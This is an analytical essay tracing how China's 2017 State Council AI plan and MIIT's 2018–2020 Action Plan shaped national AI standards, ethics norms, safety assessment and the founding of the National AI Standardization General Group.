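# China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan as the mandate for national AI standards

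## How China made technical standards before the 2017 plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan). It set a goal for China to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called for technical standards, ethics norms and a system for assessing AI safety, among many other things. In December the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) turned part of this into targets for 2018 to 2020 in a Three-Year Action Plan (the Action Plan). In January 2018 the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which approves national standards, set up the National AI Standardization General Group (the General Group) to coordinate the work.

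These seven months matter because standards have since become one of China's main tools for governing AI. Before launching a model there, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and pass that regulator's standards, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). It is less clear than the dates suggest that the two plans led to the General Group and set its agenda, because Chinese committees and an international body were already working on AI standards before July 2017, within a much older system.

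### Kinds of standard, and their force

The US-China Business Council's *Standards Setting in China* (2020) defines a technical standard, roughly, as a requirement, guideline or specification that helps products work together or holds them to some level of quality and safety. A standard may, for example, define a term or set the format of a speech recogniser's output.

The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), passed by the National People's Congress Standing Committee, sets out the kinds of standard that exist in China. National standards are either mandatory or recommended. Mandatory ones protect health, life and property, national security and the environment, or meet basic needs of economic and social management. The State Council approves them or authorises another body to do so, and nobody may make, sell or import a product that falls short of them. SAC issues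 the recommended ones, which the state "encourages" people to use but does not require. Where no recommended national standard exists, a ministry may write an industry standard for its own sector. Provinces write local standards to suit local conditions, and companies can write enterprise standards for themselves. Associations and industry alliances write association standards, which some translators call "community" or "group" standards. None of these may set weaker requirements than the mandatory national standards.

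The revised Standardization Law was new when the General Group started. The legislature passed it on 4 November 2017, by 148 votes to one according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, and it took effect on 1 January 2018. It was the first revision since 1988. The older law covered industrial products, construction and environmental protection, and the revision added agriculture, services and social programs, according to Xinhua's *China's top legislature closes bi-monthly session* (2017). The revised law also requires the State Council to set up a mechanism for coordinating standards that cut across ministries, a problem AI poses. Legislators held their first reading in April 2017, three months before the 2017 Plan was released, so the general reform of standards was already under way.

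DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) explained that Chinese domestic standards often spell out the details of a higher law, and that companies can be audited even against "recommended" standards, which are not formally binding. The usual example at the time was the Personal Information Security Specification, due to take effect in May 2018. The Cybersecurity Law had two vague lines on collecting and using personal data, and the specification was the only detailed account of what the government expected. Samm Sacks reported in CSIS's *China's Emerging Data Privacy System and GDPR* that the specification's lead drafter, Hong Yanqing, saw it as one way to comply with the law, and perhaps not the only one. Sacks still expected officials to consult it in reviews and approvals, which gave companies a strong reason to follow it.

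In early 2018 that was still a forecast, because the specification had not yet come into force. The Standardization Law provides a second and firmer way for recommended standards to bind companies. It requires companies to announce which standards they apply, including recommended ones, and makes them liable in civil law if their products fall short of what they announced. A later AI document points strongly in the same direction. In October 2023 the national committee for information security standards, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), under which a provider must check its service against the document item by item and submit the results when it files with the authorities. A company that ignores such a document cannot complete its filing, whatever the document's formal rank.

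### Who answers to whom

SAC administers standardization nationwide. It is now part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, a ministry-level agency under the State Council. In April 2018 that agency absorbed the older quality regulator, which had drafted the new law. Recommended standards are drafted by technical committees, standing bodies of experts that the law requires to have "broad representation". Each committee has a number and a field. For example, TC 28 covers information technology and TC 260 covers information security. SAC and the Cyberspace Administration both supervise TC 260, which helps explain why its documents are so close to regulation.

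MIIT, a ministry with its own sector to run, is outside this line. It can issue industry standards for that sector without SAC's approval, though it must file them with SAC. It also has a standards institute, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which DigiChina described as the main player in standards for information and communications technology. CESI is subordinate to MIIT, but much of its work is on national standards, which SAC is responsible for. A department of SAC and a department of MIIT guided the AI white paper that CESI published in January 2018 (the 2018 White Paper), according to its English edition (CESI, 2018).

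The State Council ranks above all of them. SESEC's *Analysis on Policies and Standards on the Development of AI in China* (2021), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standardization, divides AI policies into State Council documents, such as the 2017 Plan, and departmental documents, such as MIIT's Action Plan. A State Council document of this rank is an instruction to officials. One from 2025, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases AI Plus Policy*, is addressed to every provincial government and every ministry. The recipients then write their own plans. Sheehan writes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the 2017 Plan led to a series of these subsidiary plans, sector by sector.

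It is debatable how much a plan like this directs anyone. In MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Matt Sheehan compared the 2017 Plan to a "wish list". In his account, the central government names hundreds of things it would like to see, and ambitious local officials hoping for promotion pick some and fund them with subsidies and public contracts. This fits robots and research centres better than it fits standards, because a mayor can subsidise a laboratory but cannot issue a national standard. Only SAC and a handful of central ministries could act on the plan's standards goals, so any effect it had on standardization should show in what those bodies did next.

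### *Anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". The translators of TC260's 2023 draft took safety to mean preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and security to mean preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage. They chose "safety" for the title, although the drafters' own English title has "security". The English edition of the 2018 White Paper translates *anquan* as "safety" in the chapter on AI's risks and as "security" in the chapter on future standards.

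So a demand for *anquan* standards may concern people's control over AI systems, hacking, or forbidden content. Forbidden content has since become prominent. Standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in 2025 list 31 main risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first, as China Media Project pointed out. But it would be a mistake to assume the same priorities in 2017. TC 260's AI-related projects in January 2018 dealt with fingerprint and face login, car electronics and industrial control networks, which is information security in the ordinary sense.

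### AI standards before July 2017

CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), the Chinese text of the 2018 White Paper, contains the fullest inventory of existing standards. Only four published national standards had artificial intelligence as their subject, and all were vocabularies: basic concepts and expert systems (2001), then speech recognition and synthesis, machine learning, and neural networks (all 2006). They share their titles and part numbers with international vocabularies published six to nine years earlier, between 1995 and 1999. In 2015 the international standards bodies replaced those separate vocabularies with a general one that included their terms. In 2017 China's official definition of machine learning still dated from 2006, the year CESI gives for the start of deep learning.

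Otherwise the work was about particular technologies, and five committees shared it.

| Committee | Field | AI-related work by January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| TC 28 | Information technology | The four vocabularies; five published standards on Chinese speech recognition, speech synthesis and speaker recognition; work on fingerprint and face recognition, cloud computing and big data |
| TC 159 | Automation systems and integration | Industrial robots: vocabulary, characteristics, grippers, coordinate systems |
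| TC 242 | Audio, video and multimedia | Drafts on virtual-reality sound, health wristbands and care for the elderly at home |
| TC 260 | Information security | Fingerprint, face and iris authentication; car electronics; industrial control networks |
| TC 268 | Intelligent transport | Short-range radio links between vehicles and roads; data security and digital certificates for traffic systems |

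Some of this work was substantial. TC 28 had working groups on voice, body-movement and brain-computer interfaces, and in 2017 it won approval for an international project on emotion-sensing interfaces. The committees' work also overlapped. TC 28 and TC 260 both covered fingerprints and faces, and TC 260 shared connected cars with TC 268. CESI complained that each committee kept to its own field, that the boundaries between them were unclear and that nobody coordinated the whole. CESI was not neutral, since it houses the secretariat of the body created to do the coordinating, but its list of projects supports the complaint.

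Under testing and evaluation, CESI's inventory lists only one standard, a planned guide to grading AI systems. A reference architecture for AI, meaning an agreed description of a system's parts and how they connect, was also only planned. On *anquan*, CESI found standards for certain applications, such as biometrics and automated driving, and for supporting matters such as data protection, but few on the safety of AI itself.

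According to SESEC, AI first became a key task in the State Council's 2015 opinions on "Internet Plus", a policy of bringing the internet into every industry. A three-year plan to carry out the opinions for AI followed in May 2016. Its English text, CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, has a section on standards. The plan's goal was to have the basics of an AI standardization system in place by 2018. It called for basic general-purpose technical standards, as well as standards for interconnection, industry applications, cybersecurity and privacy protection. It also called for assessments of how intelligent AI systems are, more Chinese participation in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the export of Chinese AI standards.

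The 2017 Plan names the same five types in the same order, so on technical standards the State Council repeated what a lower-ranking plan had requested fourteen months earlier. The 2016 text does not mention ethics or assign any particular body to write or coordinate the standards. The lack of an assigned body may partly explain why even a modern standard for AI terminology was still on the to-do list when CESI took stock in January 2018.

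### The international subcommittee, SC 42

International work on AI standards was proceeding on a separate schedule. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write their information technology standards through a joint committee, JTC 1, whose Chinese counterpart is TC 28. From 29 July to 31 August 2017, JTC 1 surveyed some of its subcommittees and working groups on how much their work involved AI. At its annual meeting in Vladivostok on 6 October, it resolved to create a subcommittee on AI, SC 42. The eighteen national bodies present, including China's and the United States', approved the resolution unanimously.

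The founding papers, which the IEC (2017) circulated for ratification, give SC 42 the jobs of leading JTC 1's own AI programme and guiding other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. They recommend four topics. The first is foundational standards, which settle terms and frameworks. Two such proposals, on concepts and terminology and on a framework for machine-learning systems, were already out for a vote. The other topics are computational methods (the techniques inside AI systems), trustworthiness (including robustness and freedom from unwanted bias) and societal concerns, including ethics. The papers cite the growth in AI products, government interest and possible new regulation as reasons for creating SC 42. JTC 1 had already looked at national AI strategies in general, but the papers do not single out China's.

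The United States got the secretariat and the chair. China expressed interest in a vice-chair's post and offered to host the first meeting. It had a commercial reason to want a prominent place, since companies whose patents form part of an international standard collect royalties from everyone who builds to it. DigiChina also cited a political motive, the long-standing complaint that Chinese representatives had been absent when others wrote the rules of the global internet. The 2016 plan had already referred to raising China's *huayuquan* (话语权), its "right to speak", through AI standards.

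ISO's management board sent comments, and formal approval by ISO and the IEC became final only after SC 42's first meeting in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The offer to host still gave China a deadline that appears in neither of its own plans. By the spring of 2018, its delegates would need a common position on a subject that five of its committees had so far handled separately.

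## The State Council's plan of July 2017

The State Council completed the 2017 Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Most of the document concerns research and industry. Its list of "focus tasks" is 6,704 words long in English, by MacroPolo's count, and includes maritime robots, parcel sorting and smart fisheries. Standards, ethics and safety assessment appear near the end, in Part V, among the "guarantee measures" meant to help the industry grow. Part V also covers tax relief, retraining for workers and programming lessons in schools.

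### The standards passage

The passage on standards (V.3) is a single paragraph that also covers intellectual property. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists four principles for AI standards: security, availability, interoperability and traceability. Interoperability normally means that products from different makers work together, and traceability means that someone can follow a result or a fault back to its source. The plan defines none of the four, and the Chinese for "availability" (可用性) could equally mean usability. China would follow these principles to "gradually establish and improve" the same five families of standards as in the 2016 plan, from standards common to all AI to standards for privacy protection.

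In the passage, only industry writes standards. The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) urges industry associations and alliances to write standards for driverless vehicles and service robots. It also encourages AI companies to help write international standards or lead the work. Neither task needs a new state body, since the revised Standardization Law lets associations and alliances write their own standards. This fits one of the plan's general principles, which gives companies the main role in writing product standards for their industries.

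The rest of the passage covers commercial aims. Chinese technical standards should "go out" into the world and help Chinese AI products and services enter foreign markets. The government would also link patent protection to standardization and set up a public patent pool, in which patent owners license their inventions jointly. Companies' hopes of earning royalties from standards are in some tension with the pool's stated purpose of spreading new technology, and the plan has no rule for choosing between them.

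Standards also appear in many other places in the plan. Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks, writing for DigiChina in 2018, counted 24 uses of the Chinese word for standards (标准) against 26 of the word for policy (政策), and concluded that the plan was in part a "standards-centered policy". The figure of 24 is correct. Seven of the uses are in V.3, four are in a paragraph on robots, and others concern virtual reality, smart manufacturing, household appliances and technology shared with the military. Two are in the phrase "standard test datasets", where the word is only an adjective, and one is in a list of subjects that AI specialists should know. The count shows that the drafters had standards in mind for many industries, but not how much standards mattered to them compared with research or investment, or who was supposed to write them.

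### Ethics and safety assessment

The ethics passage (V.1) is part of a paragraph on laws, regulations and norms that "promote the development of AI". Much of it concerns civil and criminal liability for harm done by AI applications, and the protection of privacy and property. On ethics, the plan calls for research, a "multi-level" structure for making moral judgements, an ethical framework for people and machines working together, and a code of conduct. In the Chinese text, the code is clearly for the staff who develop and design AI products, but DigiChina's English translation loses this detail. The passage also calls for international research on "robot alienation", a term the plan does not explain.

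The passage on safety assessment (V.4) is the most detailed of the three. It uses *anquan* very broadly, starting with national security and state secrets, then telling officials to watch AI's effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. Regulators would oversee AI from the design of an algorithm to its application, holding designers accountable and supervising how people use the products.

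The plan then calls for evaluating the complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability and potential economic impact of AI systems. Interpretability is the degree to which people can explain why a system produced a given output. China would develop systematic test methods and indicators, build a test platform that works across different fields, and promote safety certification. The focus tasks also include a planned platform for public data, test datasets and tools for checking the safety of algorithms. At least part of the work on safety testing was therefore an ordinary research project, which the science ministry knew how to fund.

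### The timetable

The plan's three steps are best known for their economic targets, but they cover standards, ethics and safety as well.

| Year | Technical standards | Ethics and law | Safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First AI technical standards | First ethics norms, policies and regulations in some areas | No target |
| 2025 | No target | First system of laws, regulations, ethics norms and policies | A capacity to assess and control AI safety |
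| 2030 | No target | A fuller system of the same | No target |

The plan sets a target for standards only for 2020. The same sentence calls for a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan, but it gives no figure for standards. The plan describes what China would achieve in standards by 2020, and in ethics and law by 2020 and 2025, as 初步, "initial" or "preliminary", so officials could claim success with a handful of documents.

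### Who was to carry it out

Neither Section V.3 nor the passages on ethics and safety name an agency or create a body. Part VI, on implementation, puts science officials in charge. A leading group on science and technology reform coordinates the plan as a whole. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the major research projects with other departments and houses the office that implements the plan. An advisory committee advises the government on strategy. For everything else, the plan gives a general instruction to break down the tasks and decide later which units are responsible and by when.

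The science ministry held its kick-off meeting on 15 November 2017. CSET reports that the office brought together representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) counts 15 agencies besides the science ministry. The advisory committee had 27 members, including 17 academicians and five people from companies. Its head, Pan Yunhe, specialised in advanced manufacturing. Judging by the affiliations Triolo and Goodrich list, the member closest to standards work was Li Bin of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

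The science ministry was an odd place to put goals about standards, since it does not approve national standards. It is small, but according to Triolo and Goodrich it controls most of the central government's research money, and it had run earlier programmes that produced some of the technology behind AI. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) thought that a "waning" ministry was using AI to stay relevant by tying it to nearly every other major science programme. They also suspected that some phrases in the plan were meant to placate other parts of the bureaucracy and would have no effect on policy. Still, they considered the plan's attention to regulation and ethics unusually foresighted.

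### A command or a signal

Formally, the plan is an order. The State Council's covering notice is addressed to every provincial government and every ministry, and in the English edition, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), it ends with "please carefully implement". At least some ministries acted on it. In April 2018 the education ministry published an AI action plan for universities, *高等学校人工智能创新行动计划* (2018). The first reason it gave for the plan was to implement the State Council's notice.

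Several scholars doubt that the plan commanded much. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, adopt Sheehan's reading of the plan as a "wish list" and call it a stamp of approval that made AI projects safer for local officials to back. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, argues that the plan formalised an existing priority and signalled it to everyone. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan's release. In Ding's account, the central government provides guidance, but companies, laboratories, local governments and its own agencies pursue their own interests.

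Zeng (2020) goes further in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* and argues that, contrary to the usual account, the 2017 Plan was an upgrade of local policy. Fourteen provinces had issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council issued its own. Some later relabelled their old plans as responses to the new one, hoping for central support, so on this view the apparent rush to obey it was partly for show.

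Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh start from the opposite position in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, treating the plan as a mandated central policy and tracing how it spread. Their data give some support to both sides. Seventeen provinces and municipalities issued their own versions between 2017 and 2019, Jiangxi within a month and a half. Beijing's came only in May 2023, when seven provinces and regions, including Hebei and Hainan, still had none. The mandate was weak if the capital could wait nearly six years to act on it. But where local governments expected growth, they promised more than the State Council had asked for. Their 2020 targets for the core AI industry added up to about 432 billion yuan, nearly three times the national goal. They said much less about national security and international competition.

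Nearly all of this evidence is about provinces and industry. For the central bodies that control national standards, the education ministry is a better guide. Its response suggests that a ministry with an obvious role in the plan had to produce something but could largely choose what. This pressure was weaker on standards, because the plan did not assign them to any agency. Unless it was named in the later division of tasks, SAC could have done nothing for years without disobeying anyone. For standards, therefore, "signal" seems the better description, because the plan gave any agency that wanted to act a strong reason to do so and an authority to cite.

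### What became of the ethics norms

The science ministry kept responsibility for AI ethics. It formed an expert committee on AI governance, with members from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies, including the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition firm Megvii. In 2019 the ministry issued the committee's eight principles for "responsible AI", which include fairness, privacy, safety and shared responsibility. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published in June 2021, described them as the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time.

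The principles also promote harmony between people and machines, which Nesta considered unique among the world's statements on AI ethics. MERICS suggested that the phrase, together with the 2017 Plan's call for "public opinion guidance", might point to an intention to prepare society for more monitoring. That is possible, but the plan had also asked for an ethical framework for people and machines working together, and harmony is a fairly natural principle for such a framework.

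In September 2021 the same committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which cover the management, development, supply and use of AI. The part on development comes closest to the code of conduct for designers that the State Council had wanted. Under it, developers should regulate themselves, improve the quality of their data, make their systems safer and more transparent, and avoid bias.

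Both documents set out principles without penalties, so their effect depends largely on whether companies follow them. Shortly before the 2021 norms appeared, MERICS found a large gap between principle and practice. Megvii was one of the few companies with an ethics committee, and one of the international members it listed said he had never joined. The 2017 Plan relied partly on industry self-discipline. But the government is often a major customer of these companies, and MERICS pointed out that their pledges were hard to reconcile with their sales of facial recognition and ethnic profiling tools to the police.

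### What became of safety assessment

In October 2019 the information security committee, TC 260, produced a white paper, translated by CSET, that dealt mainly with the security of AI itself. The committee's working group on big data security started the project. The paper surveyed threats, listed China's existing AI security standards and proposed a framework for new ones.

The preface cites the 2017 Plan in support, though the sentence it quotes comes from V.3, on standards, rather than V.4, on safety assessment. Before that, it cites Xi Jinping's demand at a Politburo study session for AI that is secure, reliable and controllable. Chinese official documents often begin with such citations. Citing the plan shows that the drafters found it useful as an authority, but they might have written the paper without it.

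Binding rules came later, from the Cyberspace Administration. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a time of heavy investment and minimal regulation, when the science ministry led and the Cyberspace Administration was marginal. The Cyberspace Administration then took over. Its rules on recommendation algorithms date from March 2022, those on deepfakes from January 2023 and its interim measures on generative AI from July 2023. A case study for AIPOWW, an observatory on AI and work, dates China's new era of AI regulation from the 2017 Plan, which is fair as a description of what the government intended but not of its practice in the first few years.

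Singer and Sheehan think many provisions in the first two sets of rules are too vague to enforce, such as a duty to spread "positive energy". But the rules created a compulsory register of algorithms, which the regulator later adapted for generative AI. Through the rules, its staff also gained practice in dealing with AI companies and learning what information to ask for. The State Council had wanted this sort of capacity by 2025.

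The tests come from TC 260. Under its draft safety requirements of October 2023, a provider of a generative AI service had to ask its model at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. A recommended national standard developed from this work took effect on 1 November 2025 and still applies in 2026.

On paper, China met the 2020 target for ethics with its 2019 principles. It barely met the target for regulations, for which Singer and Sheehan found only preliminary responses by early 2020. TC 260 was still proposing a framework for AI security standards fourteen months before the deadline.

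The record for 2025 is better. By then China had several binding regulations, though no general AI law, and it could assess and control at least one kind of AI, the generative services that companies offer to the public. The method is narrower than the one in V.4 because it deals largely with a model's output. Political content comes first among the risks, whereas the State Council had stressed uncertainty, interpretability and economic impact. Providers also do the checking themselves, without the shared test platform proposed in the plan.

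It is also doubtful how much of this the plan caused. The plan does not mention the Cyberspace Administration, which did most of this work. Singer and Sheehan trace the agency's rules to worries that recommendation feeds and deepfakes would weaken the party's control of information, and then to the arrival of ChatGPT. They write that Chinese policymakers did not yet see in 2017 what generative models could do.

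## The industry ministry's action plan for 2018 to 2020

The State Council's 2017 Plan did not put any agency in charge of technical standards, and MIIT was one of the agencies with a reason to take them on. Less than five months later, MIIT published the Action Plan, which cites two mandates, the 2017 Plan and Made in China 2025, an older strategy for upgrading manufacturing. *Three Year Action Plan Focuses on Next Generation Artificial Intelligence*, by USITO, an office that represents American technology companies in Beijing, described the Action Plan as MIIT's way of carrying out the 2017 Plan's first phase, which ran to 2020.

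The safest publication date for the plan is 14 December 2017, though sources differ slightly. Liu Jiamin writes in a January 2018 briefing for the Japanese bank Mizuho that MIIT completed the plan on 13 December and published it the next day. USITO also gives 14 December, as does *Key AI guidelines unveiled* (Ma, 2017), a China Daily report from 15 December. *Translation* (2018), Triolo and Kania's English version for DigiChina, dates the release notice 12 December.

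The Action Plan has four tasks. The first is to develop eight groups of products: connected cars, service robots, drones, medical imaging systems, systems that identify people on video, speech systems, machine translation and smart home products. The second covers core components: sensors, chips for neural networks and open-source platforms. The third is smart manufacturing, and the fourth is a "support system" of data, standards, networks and security. Lu Chuncong, of a think tank affiliated with MIIT, told Ma that the July plan focused on technological breakthroughs, while the new one emphasized industry more.

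### Standards, testing and security

The Action Plan places standards under the support system, in a paragraph that also deals with patents. The Chinese text calls for a standards system for the AI industry, meaning an ordered list of existing and planned standards. It names four families of standards instead of the 2017 Plan's five because it combines security and privacy. It also calls for a system to evaluate the intelligence, reliability and safety of important AI products and services. This evaluation is narrower than the State Council's safety assessment, which extended to interpretability and economic impact, but closer to something a laboratory could do.

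By 2020 China was to have "initially" established the standards system and to have a pilot testing platform, run by a third party, that was already evaluating products. Triolo and Kania leave out "initially" in this passage, which makes the goal look more demanding than it was.

The plan also calls for standard test data sets to be built and opened up by 2020. A test data set is a collection of examples, such as recordings or photographs, for which people have already worked out the right answers. Buyers can compare products' scores only if every company tests on the same set.

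The last part of the support system is a security platform with four basic abilities: "situational awareness" (态势感知), testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response. MIIT used "situational awareness" in the network security sense, which means keeping an up-to-date picture of attacks and weaknesses across many systems. AI safety researchers use the same English phrase for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. The passage is about finding vulnerabilities and detecting attacks in products such as connected cars and smart homes, so *anquan* here mostly means security in the ordinary sense.

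The Action Plan is nearly as vague as the State Council's 2017 Plan about who should write the standards. It calls for government, companies, industry associations, alliances and think tanks to coordinate better on setting standards, among other things. This is somewhat closer to the idea of a General Group than anything in the 2017 Plan's standards passage, but the Action Plan does not mention SAC or propose a new body.

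### Targets that need a definition

The Action Plan probably did more for standards through its numerical targets than through its paragraph on standards. Somebody has to measure whether Chinese speech recognition has reached the target of 96% accuracy, and two laboratories will get different results unless they use similar recordings and count errors in the same way. The plan also calls for the technology to be "internationally advanced", but officials can argue indefinitely about whether it is.

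The main accuracy targets are the same in the Chinese text and the English translation. The right-hand column below lists some of what the plan does not specify.

| Product | Target for 2020 | What a tester would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 96% average accuracy for Chinese across several settings; over 92% at five metres; over 90% for working out what the user wants | How much background noise, which accents, and whether to count errors by character or by sentence |
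| Face recognition | Over 97% detection and over 90% correct recognition in complex, moving scenes | How many faces are in the database |
| Medical imaging | Over 95% detection, under 1% false negatives, under 5% false positives | What each figure is a percentage of |
| Translation between Chinese and English | Over 85% accuracy | What makes a translation accurate |

Face detection means finding a face in a picture, and face recognition means identifying whose it is. A system that gets 90% right when choosing among a hundred people may do much worse with a million, so the recognition target means little without the size of the database.

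Some targets don't have this problem. The plan calls for acoustic sensors with a signal-to-noise ratio of 70 decibels and for smart televisions to reach 90% of the market, and neither target depends on a new AI standard.

The imaging target is the strangest, because its two figures conflict under the usual definitions. It sets a detection rate above 95% and a false-negative rate below 1%. The false-negative rate is normally the share of diseased patients whom the system wrongly clears, so the two rates add up to 100%. A false-negative rate below 1% therefore requires a detection rate above 99%, which makes the 95% figure redundant. In 1,000 scans of patients with a disease, the first figure allows almost 50 misses and the second fewer than 10.

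MIIT may have had other definitions in mind. Suppose a system reads those 1,000 scans and 9,000 from healthy people. It finds 960 of the patients and wrongly flags 360 of the healthy people. Its 40 misses are 4% of the patients, which fails the target. But they are only 0.4% of all the scans and about 0.5% of the 8,680 scans it cleared, and either figure would pass. If there were only 1,000 healthy people, the same 40 misses would be 2% of all the scans, and the system would fail on that definition too, although it would be no worse at finding disease.

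Alternatively, the detection rate may be calculated per lesion and the false-negative rate per patient. A system could then miss one of a patient's three lung nodules and still flag the patient correctly. The plan does not specify which reading is right. Nobody could check whether a system met the target until a test standard defined the rates, the mix of cases and the method for determining which patients had the disease.

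### No mention of ethics

The English translation of the Action Plan contains no call for ethics norms, and the Chinese original never uses the word for ethics, *lunli* (伦理). The nearest passage calls for research on AI policies, laws and regulations to create a good environment for the industry. China's State Council, by contrast, had listed making ethics rules among the government's jobs.

The omission does not show that MIIT opposed such rules, since the Action Plan is an industrial programme and the science ministry was in charge of carrying out the 2017 Plan as a whole. Still, because of the omission, the Action Plan could have prompted standards for testing speech recognisers or securing connected cars, but if the General Group put ethics on its agenda, the idea came from another source.

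### The 2018 call for applicants

In November 2018 MIIT invited companies, universities and research institutes to take on the plan's tasks. CSET's *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation in the New Generation* lists 16 areas, and the Chinese application form adds a seventeenth for anything else. MIIT would normally choose up to five applicants in each subfield. Chosen applicants who finished their tasks could apply for an evaluation by a qualified third party, and MIIT would name up to three successful ones per subfield and promote their work.

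The Chinese text of the call repeats the three imaging figures without resolving the conflict. It lists detection, false negatives and false positives as separate indicators. For face recognition in surveillance and security checks, it adds the size of the database, which the Action Plan left out.

The form also has a column where applicants explain what an indicator means or the setting in which they measure it. For their 2020 targets, they also had to describe the test and evaluation method. MIIT evidently knew that the figures meant little without this information. But it let applicants choose the definitions, so two imaging companies could both report 96% and mean different things. Expert reviewers might have noticed, but outsiders could not, because MIIT said it would not publish the indicators.

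One of the tasks open to applicants covered the testing platform and the standards system, which had the same 2020 deadline as the products. An imaging company working to that schedule would have had to develop its product before it knew how the platform would test it.

### What MIIT had achieved by 2020

In July 2020, SAC, MIIT and three other central bodies published the Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation AI Standards System (the 2020 Guidelines). The 2020 Guidelines set 2023 as the date for "initially" establishing an AI standards system. The Action Plan had used the same phrase for its 2020 target, so MIIT had in effect accepted a three-year delay five months before the deadline.

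The evidence on the testing platform is weaker. The 2020 Guidelines also call for a platform to test and verify AI standards, with services for the public, and contain no sign that one already existed. But testing a standard is different from testing a product against it, so a pilot service for products could have been running by then.

The accuracy targets are even harder to judge, because the figures applicants gave MIIT were confidential, but there is some indirect evidence about chips. The Action Plan called for a chip for training AI in data centres that could perform 128 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and more than one trillion per watt. MIIT's *2021年人工智能产业创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2021), a later call for applicants, set the same speed as a target for 2023 but allowed the chip to use up to 400 watts, which works out at about 0.3 trillion operations a second per watt. Some company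 may have met the original target on time, but MIIT would probably not have set a lower efficiency target for 2023 if such chips had been common.

MIIT has kept using these calls, including one in 2025 for AI medical devices, run jointly with the drug regulator. *关于开展2025年人工智能医疗器械创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) requires the lead applicant for a diagnostic product to be the organisation that intends to register it as a medical device. The developer of an imaging system therefore has to satisfy a regulator as well as MIIT's reviewers, which is a better safeguard than a figure the developer defines for itself.

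### MIIT's own standards committee

MIIT has since taken a larger part in AI standards. Chinese joint documents usually name the lead agency first. The 2020 Guidelines listed SAC first and MIIT last, while the next set, dated 5 June 2024, reversed their positions and omitted the science ministry.

CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System for the National* (2025), a translation of the 2024 document, also shows a change in the goals. By 2026 China was to write more than 50 new national and industry standards, help write at least 20 international ones, and have more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards. These targets are much easier to check than the goal of an "initially" established system, although the number of standards does not measure their quality. The guidelines put testing and evaluation among the basic standards and have a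 separate branch for safety and governance.

On 27 December 2024 MIIT held the first meeting of its own AI standards committee, which Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* describes as the ministry's first standardization committee in any field. TechNode reported that the committee had 41 members, including people from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. It writes industry standards, not national ones. Its secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank where Lu worked, not at CESI.

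Ethics was missing in 2017, but MIIT's preparatory plan for the committee now includes standards on "science and technology ethics", along with standards for identifying and preventing AI risks.

SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* reported that the committee had more than 800 member organisations and eight working groups after a year. By 30 December 2025, 88 standards had passed working-group review, though many still needed the ministry's approval. SESEC also thought the committee might compete with SAC's AI subcommittee, which by SESEC's rough count had produced more than 80 national and industry standards. According to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, MIIT set up another committee on 26 December 2025, for humanoid robots and other AI systems with bodies. AI standards work is now spread across more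 committees than in 2017, when CESI was already complaining that nobody coordinated them.

Some of the testing the Action Plan called for now exists. CAICT ran a first round of robot tests based on one of the MIIT committee's standards, which was then about to be published. The tests covered nine real-world settings, and six companies completed them. CAICT is a third party in that it does not make the robots, but it is close to the ministry that promotes the industry, and it houses the committee that wrote the standard.

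MIIT and seven other bodies returned to the subject in a policy on AI in manufacturing, which they completed in December 2025 and published in January 2026. The policy, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), names five standards bodies that should help, with MIIT's committee first. It supports benchmarks for large models and regular publication of the results, which would let outsiders see the kind of scores that MIIT kept confidential in 2018. It also calls for the ability to monitor AI security risks and warn of them early, and for guidelines on reporting and sharing information about them. MIIT had wanted a platform with much the same functions by 2020.

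## The General Group and its first agenda

On 18 January 2018, five weeks after MIIT published the Action Plan, SAC set up the General Group and a separate expert advisory group. The fullest account of the founding is a 21st Century Business Herald report, machine-translated into English as *National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Overall Group established to promote AI standardization process*. Zhao Bo, the dean of CESI, headed the General Group. The candidates for deputy head came from Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Beihang University and an institute for industrial instruments. The translation lists another candidate from "HKUST", a Hong Kong university, but this is probably a mistake for iFlytek, a speech technology company with a similar Chinese name.

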